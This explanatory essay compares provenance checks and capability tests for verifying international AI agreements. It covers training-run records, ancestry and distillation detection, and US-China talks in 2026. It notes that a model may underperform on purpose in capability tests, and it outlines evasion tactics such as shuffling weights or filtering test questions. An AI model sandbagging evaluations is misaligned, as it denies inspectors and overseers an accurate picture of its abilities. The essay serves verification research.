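# Testing what deployed AI models can do, instead of proving where they came from, to verify international agreements

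## What an AI agreement would need to verify

In arms control, verification means checking that the other parties to an agreement are keeping to it. If states ever agree to limit how capable an AI model anyone may build or run, they will need some form of verification. Inspectors could use provenance checks, which trace how a developer made each model (from which data, with how much computation, and starting from which earlier model), or capability tests, which measure what the models now running can do. Most early proposals focused on how models are made, and in particular on counting the computation used.

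### Training a model and copying it

A large AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, consists mostly of a long list of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Training sets the weights. The developer's computers repeatedly run the model on enormous quantities of text and other data, compare its output with the output the developer wants, and adjust the weights slightly. Inference means running the finished model to produce an answer, a program or a plan, and it does not change the weights.

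Both activities run on specialised chips, which operators install by the thousand in data centres. Computing capacity is the amount of calculation a set of chips can do in a given time. A common unit is the H100-equivalent, which is the capacity of one H100 chip. The US company Nvidia introduced the H100 in 2022.

Training needs far more of this capacity than inference does. As a rule of thumb, training a model with N weights on D tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, while generating one token takes about 2N. Training therefore takes about as much computation as generating 3D tokens. For a model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training data, that is about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. An H100 in practice manages perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 10,000 of them would need about three and a half months. The finished weights,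 stored at one byte each, take up 400 gigabytes. One server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so it can hold and run the model. It could generate enough text for a small team of hackers, though not for millions of customers.

The figures for the most advanced models are larger. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a technical study from the research organisation RAND and others, defines large-scale AI work as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. According to the study, development of the most capable ("frontier") models was already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025.

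Distillation is also a cheaper way to get a capable model than training one from scratch. A developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, and the new model acquires much of the existing model's ability. A state that distils a foreign model, or steals its weights, may get an advanced system without a training run big enough for others to notice.

### Verification between rivals

Rival governments have little reason to take each other's word on any of this. A government that restricts its own companies while its rival does not may put its industry at a disadvantage and still face the danger. Baker and colleagues give the example of an AI system that makes it easier for terrorists to obtain weapons of mass destruction if its developer is careless about security. A state that is careful with its own systems would still be exposed to the risk from systems developed elsewhere.

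Verification usually begins with a declaration in which the host state, meaning the state whose sites and models are open to inspection, reports what it owns and how it uses it. Inspectors then check whether the declaration is true and complete. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other directly during the Cold War. In nuclear non-proliferation, an outside body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, inspects on behalf of all parties. The agency refers apparent violations to other bodies, chiefly the UN Security Council, and does not impose punishments itself. Verification does not have to end in certainty. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors might settle for 90 percent confidence and could presume a violation where a state refuses to cooperate, as nuclear inspectors can.

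Secrecy is a bigger problem when inspecting AI models than when counting missiles, because an inspector who copied a model's weights would have the model. Baker and colleagues therefore want the checks to run inside hardware that both sides trust and that releases only a small amount of information, such as a pass or a fail.

Inspectors also need something they can count, which led to proposals to measure training computation. Electricity has too many other uses to reliably indicate AI work, and a state can easily hide data and algorithms because they fit on a few disks. Thousands of AI chips are easier to monitor because they have narrower uses and fill buildings. An agreement can also set a numerical limit on computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft for a coalition led by the US and China, sets its training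 limits in FLOP, the arithmetic operations in the example above, and relies on tracking AI chips to verify them.

A limit on computation is only a proxy for what the parties presumably care about: what a model can do and what harm could follow. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this, and they make the same criticism of rules that set a maximum score on a test. A limit on computation also becomes less effective over time, because faster and more plentiful chips and more efficient algorithms reduce the computation needed for the same ability. They doubt that any agreement could hold back a fixed amount of computation, or a fixed capability, indefinitely. In their view, verification would monitor the frontier so that states understand the newest capabilities and can prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

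### Four tasks

Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four tasks. Here, a declared site is a computing facility that the host state has reported and opened to inspection, and an undeclared site is one it has not reported.

1. Confirm that the host state reported its declared uses accurately. A company might say that a cluster of chips spent the spring training a small medical model when it was training something much larger, or attribute a batch of output to a model that did not produce it.
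2. Confirm that the declared models, data and code have the properties the agreement requires. A declaration can be perfectly honest and the activity still forbidden. A company might openly deploy a model that lacks a required approval and hope that nobody notices.
3. Account for all use of known sites. The cluster that inspectors visit may do its declared work for most of the month and something else for the rest.
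4. Find hidden sites. These could be whole data centres, extra clusters inside data centres that inspectors already know about, or large collections of chips that someone has scattered over many places.

The division is a logical one. If inspectors succeed at all four tasks, no large-scale computation is left over that could have gone into a violation. If they fail at one, the other three may not help much, because a state that means to cheat will pick the task at which the inspectors are worst. Baker and colleagues put the chance of detection for the whole regime at roughly the lowest of the four separate chances. Suppose inspectors would catch a false declaration nine times in ten but a hidden site only one time in five. A sensible cheat builds the hidden site, and the regime as a whole catches one violation in five. (This ignores the cost of building it, and the possibility of splitting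 a violation into several small ones.)

Capability testing is a way to do the second task in the list, confirming required properties. Baker and colleagues give the example of inspectors evaluating what a declared model can do and comparing the result with what the agreement allows. But in their account, this step assumes that the declaration is accurate and that the tested model is the one that did the declared work, which a test alone does not establish. They note that inspectors could have perfect tests but no confidential way to run them, or could be unaware that other, hidden models exist. Questioning a company's public chatbot would not be enough either, since the most worrying uses may never be public and a dishonest developer might recognise the testers.

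The framework covers only large-scale work. Baker and colleagues chose that scope partly because inspecting small clusters would intrude on ordinary computer owners, and they concede that a frontier model may not need wide deployment to be dangerous. The eight-chip server described earlier falls well below their threshold, so the framework would not cover it.

Much of the equipment for the four tasks also has yet to be built. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of doing these tasks. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use devices attached from outside, which would read the traffic between chips or measure things like their power consumption. They expect a determined state could get around all three until researchers make substantial progress. The other three rely on people: protected whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary espionage. States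 could start using these fairly soon, though it is unclear how well they would work.

### The diplomatic position in December 2026

No treaty gives inspectors the power to do any of the four tasks. No international body can demand a list of a country's AI data centres, count the chips in them or test a model that a foreign government or company is running. There is only a dialogue between the United States and China, which the two governments describe slightly differently.

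American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not survive the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to the channel being staffed by generalist diplomats and security officials rather than by institutions with technical capacity and authority over frontier models.

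The current dialogue dates to President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese government announced talks on AI as a formal outcome of that summit. Asia Society noted some weeks later that the American government had issued no parallel statement. Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found that the two governments' accounts of the summit as a whole differed in the same way, with Washington promoting deals and Beijing promoting a doctrine.

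On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers called for something more ambitious. They asked the US government to support work on tools that would let humanity deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development, as amodo recounts in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. They were asking for the means to verify an agreement before any such agreement existed.

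By the autumn both governments were discussing the dialogue in public, but with different names and emphases. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI at the latest round of trade talks, as part of the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington that week, the White House released a fact sheet announcing a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would meet again by November, and a channel for communication about serious incidents. The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese announcement,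 published by the state news agency Xinhua as *Urgent* (2026), matches on the substance, including the incident channel and a next round in November, but refers throughout to artificial intelligence.

China and the United States disagree over global rules, which probably matters more than the difference in names. Asked whether the dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry said the United Nations should be the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for joint discussion of globally applicable rules and standards (People's Daily Online, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November that the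 United States opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

The two presidents met in Shenzhen the same day, and the accounts again differ. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. That account mentions no military agreement and no session of the AI dialogue.

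Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that the two sides would share ways of testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the part of the dialogue closest to capability testing. Sharing methods might help each government examine the models in its own country, but it would not let either one examine the other's. Even the incident channel was still vague in mid-November, because public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

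It is also uncertain who would do the testing if the governments wanted more. Asia Society describes a gap between expertise and authority on both sides. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, has more experience evaluating frontier models than any other American agency, but it relies on voluntary arrangements with companies and cannot control what they release. China has no evaluator with clear authority. Asia Society expects the talks to take at least a year or two and to produce technical channels and narrow confidence-building measures instead of a single arms-control treaty.

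Researchers from the countries concerned have begun to work together on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, has twelve American, Chinese and European authors. They examine how to turn broad aims for governing AI into concrete claims that someone can check, and discuss three complementary approaches to checking them, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. They write that some of the mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements the United States and China could both accept will take further research and testing, as well as the involvement of public authorities and industry.

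## Proving where a model came from

A provenance check needs evidence of a model's history, whereas an identity check only confirms that a running model matches one on an agreed list. The evidence can be records that the developer keeps during training and later proves genuine, or signs of ancestry that an inspector finds in the finished model. Records suit a rule on training, such as a limit on computation, but the developer has to start keeping them before training begins. An inspector can look for signs of ancestry without these records, but has to know which earlier model to look for.

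### Records of a training run

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a design for detecting large forbidden training runs, and much of the later work on training records starts from it. (Chinchilla is a 2022 language model from DeepMind.) A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip in a training cluster holds a piece of the weights. The chip's firmware, its built-in control software, would briefly freeze the chip at random moments and save a snapshot of that piece. The timing would be random because an operator who knew the moments in advance could load false weights just in time. The firmware would also compute a hash of the snapshot, a short string that in practice only that exact snapshot can produce, and store it where the operator cannot change it. The operator would keep the snapshot itself.

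Meanwhile the developer saves a training transcript, which contains the settings, the training data in order of use, and a series of checkpoints, or full copies of the weights saved at intervals. Inspectors later pick chips at random, check them for tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the developer has to supply a transcript that leads to the matching snapshot.

Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so inspectors recompute only parts of it. They choose a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, retrain from the earlier one in each pair on the recorded data, and check whether the result is close to the later one. They cannot expect an exact match, because hardware noise makes even identical runs diverge. The retraining takes place on a disconnected cluster that both sides trust, so the inspectors never see the data or the weights. If the transcript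 passes, programs on the same cluster can check it against the rules, for example by adding up the computation or searching the data for code that exploits security holes.

The number of chips to inspect depends on how much of the stock a forbidden run would occupy. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and spreads a run of about 10²⁵ operations over a year. At the peak speed that Shavit assumes, the run needs 314 chips. If the firmware takes one snapshot every ten days on average, a chip has a 95 percent chance of recording at least one in a month of work. Each randomly drawn chip therefore has about a 0.3 percent chance of exposing the run. The chance that n draws all miss it is 0.997ⁿ, which falls to 10 percent at about 770 draws a year. A run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations occupies more chips, so 60 draws are enough to reach the same 10 percent.

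Shavit also estimated how many inspections would be needed worldwide. He assumed there were ten million chips, more than five times the stock in 2022, and that each was three times as fast as an H100. Finding a run of 10²⁵ operations would then take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. He thought this could be done with 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

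The recomputation is less secure than the sampling. It comes from proof-of-learning, a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021 to settle disputes over who owns a model. The method assumes that only the real trainer has the intermediate checkpoints, so anyone who can produce a consistent series of them is presumably the owner. Other researchers have since constructed false transcripts that pass the original check. An arms-control inspector has a harder problem, because a state that hides a training run did the training itself. It has the true transcript and may be willing to use as much computation again to produce a convincing fake.

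Shavit had no provably secure answer to this. He suggested that developers log a hash of their data and settings before training starts, when they cannot yet know which weights the firmware will record. This is hard to do in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because much of the data does not exist until training is under way. He also suggested that inspectors keep some of their checks secret. The system would not cover chips already sold without the necessary security features. It would also leave out some chips used for other work, such as climate modelling, until inspectors can reliably distinguish that work from AI training.

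*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect violations, some of which, such as transcript audits, need the host state's permission. Reporting by the chips themselves also needs an agreement on hardware design and probably more research.

A version of the spot check already exists for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model they cannot see. It divides the work into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few training steps, and records hashes of the numbers at each block's edges. The customer later picks blocks at random, and a secure enclave recomputes them. The enclave is a protected part of a processor that runs only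 agreed code and can sign a statement of what it ran. Jin and colleagues report low overhead on several open models. But their customer chose the data and settings, and the company has published a hash of the starting model, whereas an inspector would have to get that information from the state under suspicion.

### Cryptographic proofs and their cost

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince an inspector that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the private inputs, which here are the weights and training data. Checking such a proof often takes less than a second, but producing one is slow, and slower for training than for inference.

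Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang survey the existing systems in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. For a model with 13 billion weights, the fastest takes up to 15 minutes to prove a single pass through the model. Another takes about 250 seconds to prove one step of fine-tuning at the same size, but that figure is only for a method that trains a small add-on (an adapter) and leaves the original weights unchanged. A frontier training run has millions of steps and changes every weight. The paper cites an estimate from Baker and colleagues that proving full training would multiply the computation by about 500,000. At that rate, proving the three-and-a-half-month run in the previous section's example would take about 146,000 years on the same chips.

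Newer systems are quicker, partly because they prove less. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which covers only adapters, reports 17 to 31 seconds per step, depending on adapter size. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds at 13 billion, for the operations it covers. Its proof leaves out the training steps that change the weights. The developer commits to a finished set of weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the proof covers how well those weights do on it. Committing first stops the developer from tuning the model to the auditor's text, but a thief could produce the same proof with stolen weights.

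Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think they can cut the developer's cost to 2–10 percent of the cost of a training run. Under their design, the developer commits in advance to its data, starting weights and model architecture, and publishes hashes of intermediate results as it trains. Separate devices record the traffic between machines. An auditor then picks steps at random, and the developer has to prove only those. For a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, they estimate $2–10 million on a $100 million budget, mostly to make the chips give exactly repeatable results.

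Nobody has measured this on a full system, and the estimate excludes the resources needed to produce the proofs. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Both are increasingly important in frontier AI. The paper gives a timeline of about three years for a deployable proof of concept and lists thirteen problems to solve first.

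### Ancestry in the weights

If no records exist but inspectors have the weights of two models, they can test whether one descends from the other. Each layer of a neural network contains thousands of units, which the developer gives random weights before training. The order of the units has no effect on what the model does. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but leaves them in place, so unit 17 in a model still resembles unit 17 in its descendant. In a model with a different random start, the closest match to unit 17 might be unit 4,802. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, therefore check whether the units that match most closely are in the same positions in both models.

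The test pairs up the units by similarity and measures how well the pairing follows the original order. If the models are independent, every pairing is equally likely, so the test gives an exact p-value, the probability of seeing at least as good a match by chance. Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same architecture and identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. The test still worked on Llemma, whose developers had trained Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as in its original training. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Llama 2.

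A thief can defeat this version by shuffling the units. Zhu and colleagues therefore built another, which compares two sets of weights that the thief would have to shuffle in the same way to keep the model working. It has no exact guarantee against false alarms, but on 141 pairs of unrelated models its scores were spread about as evenly as true p-values would be. It still detected related pairs after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. They could not try every disguise, and a government might find one that defeats the test.

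Neither version detects distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. The student can start from its own random weights, so Zhu and colleagues count it as independent of its teacher.

### Ancestry in the outputs

Some tests need only the ability to query a suspect model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that uses the order of the training data. Language models memorize text from late in training slightly better than earlier text. The original developer can therefore take samples from its own training run and check whether the suspect model assigns higher probability to the later ones. Because developers normally shuffle their data, an unrelated model would show this pattern only by chance, and the tester can set the false-alarm rate exactly.

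They tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion weights. The p-value was at most about one in a hundred million in all but six cases. The three weakest results came from models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so the fine-tuning that made their origin harder to detect had also made them less capable.

The experiment also revealed an apparently false declaration. According to its documentation, pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on a dataset without duplicates, but the order test indicated that it was trained on the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). This was probably an innocent mistake, but an inspector would want to find this kind of error in a state's declaration.

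The tester needs the training data in the order it was used, but companies guard this data for commercial and legal reasons. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only part of it, such as the Wikipedia articles.

Other tests compare the models' answers and don't need the training data. *Witness Overlap* (2026) applied an existing test of this kind to 160 related pairs of models and 2,400 unrelated ones. The test identified 146 of the related pairs and wrongly flagged one unrelated pair. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that returns a list of likely relatives with a limit on the error rate. When two of 50 candidates were true relatives, the lists averaged 2.1 models and achieved 96 percent coverage, but the paper's experiments used only models with at most 3 billion weights.

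These figures mostly come from models whose makers had no reason to hide their origin. *Stemma* (2026), which presents another test of this type, explicitly assumes that nobody has altered the model or its interface to evade detection. A state with a stolen model might well make such changes, for instance by filtering out the test questions. The detection rates therefore probably overstate how well these tests would work in arms control.

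### Traces of a teacher

Distillation is harder to detect than copying because the student takes only text from its teacher. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* that having an earlier version of the student helps. They collect text from each candidate teacher and measure the average loss per token of both the student and the earlier version on that text. Loss is lower when a model predicts the text better. A teacher's score is the earlier version's loss minus the student's. The true teacher should have the highest score, because the student learned to imitate its text.

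The researchers distilled 24 student models from three teacher models and kept the 19 that had improved. The method picked the right teacher from four candidates for all 19. It also picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates as the teacher of seven public models that other developers had distilled from it.

Deciding whether any of the candidates was the teacher was much harder. The researchers had to set a threshold for how large a lead counts as evidence of distillation. Their decisions were right 83 percent of the time on new students of familiar teachers, but only 61 percent on teachers they had not used to set the threshold. When they removed an unfamiliar true teacher from the list, the test wrongly identified another model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases.

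The result also depends on whether the tester has the teacher's reasoning traces, the working a model writes out before its answer. When the tester had only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, the method identified the teacher in none of the real cases. Commercial developers often withhold these traces, so an inspector would need their help to get them.

A developer can prepare for this by watermarking its output. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words that depends on a secret key, and a model trained on the text picks up a faint trace of it. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this trace, developed at Meta. The researchers take text from the suspect model and calculate how training on it would change the weights of a small neutral model. They remove the changes that text from clean models would also cause, then compare the remainder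 with the effect of text watermarked with the real key and with 999 decoy keys. A model that was not trained on the watermarked text has a one in 1,000 chance of matching the real key best.

At that false-alarm rate, the test caught 79 percent of 1,200 distilled models with the easiest of three watermark settings and 45 percent with the hardest. The best earlier method caught 29 and 1.3 percent. Most of the models the test missed had failed to learn the task. But in the hardest setting, it did no better than chance when watermarked text made up a tenth or less of the training data. The test also works mainly when its questions cover the subject the model was distilled on. Chang and colleagues distilled their models on mathematics, and questions about code revealed very little.

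Further training can hide the trace. After the researchers fine-tuned their students on clean reasoning text, the test caught about 1 percent of them at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, which is no better than chance. A test with access to the weights still caught 82 percent in the easiest watermark setting and 95 percent in the hardest, but it used the text the student had learned from, which an inspector might not have. Reinforcement learning left the trace largely intact.

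*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu and Robey, 2026) describes another approach, which is to choose the teacher's words so that they leave a strong mark on a student, with less loss of quality than earlier methods. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) proposes a test that needs the student's weights but not the teacher's. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) reports perfect accuracy in a small trial using only the outputs of both models, but the tester has to train a stand-in for each. Watermarks will probably be the most practical of these for a while, since some developers already use them. Chang and colleagues note that Anthropic marks the text of Claude models released since August 2026. These marks can't help identify models distilled earlier.

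### Stolen and distilled models

A stolen model was trained on someone else's chips, so the host state's chips hold no incriminating snapshots of the training. Shavit recognised that someone could copy the weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware, but he left this problem out of his design. A lineage test could expose the theft if the inspector has access to the copy and the victim helps with the comparison.

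A distilled model has its own training history, which may look lawful. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each exchange yielded 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion, about a thousandth of the training data in the previous section's example. The 10,000 chips in that example could train a model of the same size on 16 billion tokens in under three hours. The developer would also need a base model to start from, but could download one. The distillation would barely count towards a limit on computation. An auditor with the full transcript could see the training text, but would still have to recognise where it came from.

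The campaigns differed greatly in size. *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* gives at least 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax. That month, OpenAI also told a US House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to harvest outputs, according to Just Security. None of the three companies Anthropic named had responded publicly when TechInformed published its report.

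By September, Anthropic was reporting larger figures, naming seven Chinese labs and attributing 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). In the same month, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory about distillation by Chinese companies. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, describes distillation as the core of their development strategy, and says the Chinese government was probably aware. Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

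It is hard to judge from these accounts how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. A count of exchanges shows how much text someone collected, which is only loosely related to how much a model learned from it.

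At least some of the evidence also came from the teacher model's developer. Anthropic linked one campaign to Moonshot because details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff there, according to VentureBeat. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. An international inspector would not have these request logs unless the American company shared them, and China would have little reason to accept them without independent evidence.

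### Rules that need a provenance check

Some rules cover how a model was made or obtained, and no test score can show that a developer has broken them. The draft treaty in the previous section limits training computation. Inspectors cannot tell from a model's score on a hacking test whether its developer used 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ operations, because a better method can make up for less computation. A stolen copy of a model also gets the same score as the original. If an agreement prohibits theft, or requires a licence before a large training run, inspectors need some evidence of where the model came from.

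Training records can also give an earlier warning. Shavit notes that inspectors could set their detection threshold below the legal limit and so catch a forbidden run before it produces a finished model to test.

The weight tests can provide unusually strong evidence in cases of alleged theft. The victim and the accused state could each bring their weights to a neutral cluster and release only the test result. A match like the one Zhu and colleagues found between Miqu-70B and Llama 2 would rule out the most obvious defence, that the accused had trained an equally capable model from scratch.

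## The argument for testing capability instead

A lineage test can show that one state copied another's model. But if an agreement limits what models can do, inspectors could measure a model's capabilities and may not need to know who made it. How far they can rely on this approach depends on distinguishing which model is running, where it came from, and what it can do.

### Three questions about a running model

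Inspectors use an identity check to find out which model is running. If the parties keep an agreed list with a hash of each permitted model, an inspector can hash the running weights and look for a match.

Inspectors use a provenance check, based on training records or the ancestry tests in the previous section, to find out where a model came from. They run a capability test to learn what it can do. For example, they might give the model a practice computer network to break into, with a set choice of tools and amount of computation, and count how often it succeeds.

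Where a model came from and what it can do are largely independent. Two developers who have had no contact can produce models with the same score on a hacking test. A single step of further training changes a model's hash but barely affects its ability. A developer can also obey every rule on training and still end up with a model more capable than the agreement allows.

An identity check does reduce the amount of testing needed. Once inspectors have tested a model, the result holds for every exact copy that runs with the same tools, so a data centre with 10,000 copies needs one capability test and 10,000 quick comparisons. A capability test can't replace the identity check, because equal scores are only weak evidence that two models are the same.

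### Four premises

The argument for testing has four steps:

1. The agreement exists to limit what models can do.
2. Theft and distillation supply capability without a training run that inspectors could detect.
3. Tests on running models can reveal that capability.
4. Inspectors at declared sites can therefore do without proof of origin.

Some supporters of an agreement would object to the first step, because they want to stop dangerous models from existing at all. Inspectors can only test a model that someone has at least partly trained, and by then a thief may have copied the weights. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the halt has to come before anyone trains a dangerous system. Once such a system exists, governments would have to control inference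 as well as training, which would require more invasive measures. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours limits on computation partly because authorities can act on them before the capability appears.

But preventing a dangerous model from existing also limits what models can do, so the disagreement is more about timing than purpose. Early warning also doesn't help with a stolen model, which is already trained. Still, an agreement that aims to prevent dangerous models would have to keep its limits on training, and could only add tests to them.

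An agreement could also set no limit on capability. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a deal in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance so that neither takes the other by surprise. He calls this a weaker bargain than a cap on capability. Tests of finished models would come too late to give such warning.

The second step is more convincing for theft than for distillation. A thief needs no training run, but distillation involves some training, which an agreement can also limit. MIRI's draft, for example, caps post-training (further training of an existing model) at 10²³ operations, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals for AI agreements.

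This cap would stop only the largest distillation campaigns. Training the previous section's 400-billion-weight model on 16 billion tokens of collected output takes 3.8 × 10²² operations, a little over a third of the cap. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, training the same model on them would take 3.6 × 10²³ operations and exceed the cap, but training a model with 100 billion weights would take only 9 × 10²². A hundred H100s could train that smaller model in about 26 days.

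No government can currently check for this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on developers' own figures for computation. None has an independent technical way to check whether developers have avoided a threshold through distillation, fine-tuning or splitting up a training run.

Copying can still matter even if the states with the most computation stay ahead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that better algorithms also help whoever trains the largest models, who can then use their lead to build defences. But a stolen frontier model is still at the frontier when it is taken, so the thief has it before anyone has had time to build those defences.

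A more serious problem with the third step is that a test sets only a lower limit on a model's ability. Breaking into the practice network proves that a model can do it, but a model that fails might succeed with different prompts, better tools or more effort. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) give several reasons why a test may miss some of a model's ability. The evaluators may lack resources or access, nobody may have discovered the best technique yet, or the developer or the model may underperform on purpose. They think it may be impossible to prove that a test has drawn out enough of a sufficiently advanced system's ability. MIRI's *Summary*, a 2026 account of their work, adds that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

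An imperfect test is still useful, because a state thinking of running a forbidden model must weigh the chance that inspectors will catch it. Inspectors can also combine tests with other evidence. Scher and Thiergart expect that intelligence agencies could often recognise the use of a powerful model in a country's economy or armed forces. They make an exception for AI development and cyber operations, which are two of the uses that rival governments would worry about most.

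Even if the tests work, the fourth step does not follow automatically. If inspectors find an unlisted model above the capability threshold, they will want to know whether the host state trained it, stole it or downloaded it, because a secret training run would mean there is a hidden cluster to look for. They still need an identity check too, because without one the host could give them a weaker model to test.

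Inspectors could test all the models at a site first, then run provenance checks only on the few they flag. The parties could also write a rule that makes origin less important, such as a ban on running any unlicensed model above the threshold. A host running such a model would be breaking the rule however it got the model. Inspectors would then not need proof of origin in routine inspections of declared sites, but they would still need it if the rule were against theft or large training runs.

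### Seven hard cases

Suppose an agreement has a capability threshold, a list of licensed models that may exceed it, and a limit on training computation. The models in the table all run at a declared site, and inspectors can test them fully. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights. Except in the last row, each model's ability is above the threshold unless the table gives a condition.

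| Model | Which model is it? | Where did it come from? | What can it do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen model | Exact match, if the victim supplies a hash | The victim's training run, but a match alone does not prove theft | The same as the original, so inspectors flag it |
| Stolen model, trained further | No exact match | A comparison of weights may still show descent | Perhaps more than the original, so it needs its own test |
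| Distilled model | No match, because the weights are new | Hard to establish without help from the teacher's developer | Inspectors flag it if it learned enough |
| Licensed model | Match with the agreed list | The developer's licence documents | Inspectors flag it, but the agreement permits it |
| Downloaded open-weight model | Match with a public file | A public release, unless a thief published it | Inspectors flag it, and the agreement has to specify whether it is allowed |
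| Model trained under the computation limit with better algorithms | No match | Honest records that show compliance | Inspectors flag it, although the developer kept to the limit |
| Several permitted models working together | Each matches the list | Each has a lawful history | Each scores below the threshold alone, but the group may exceed it |

One company might license a model, a second might steal it, and a third might download it after the developer publishes it. All three could have exactly the same weights, so a capability test would give the same result for each. An identity check would also find the same model each time. To tell the cases apart, inspectors would need to know who holds a licence and when the developer published the weights.

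Capability tests are most useful for the distilled model and the one trained with better algorithms. Neither matches anything on a list, and both may have been trained with little computation. MIRI's draft agreement cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. The draft bans training above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring above 10²². At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need approval. This is one reason the draft also restricts research on algorithms.

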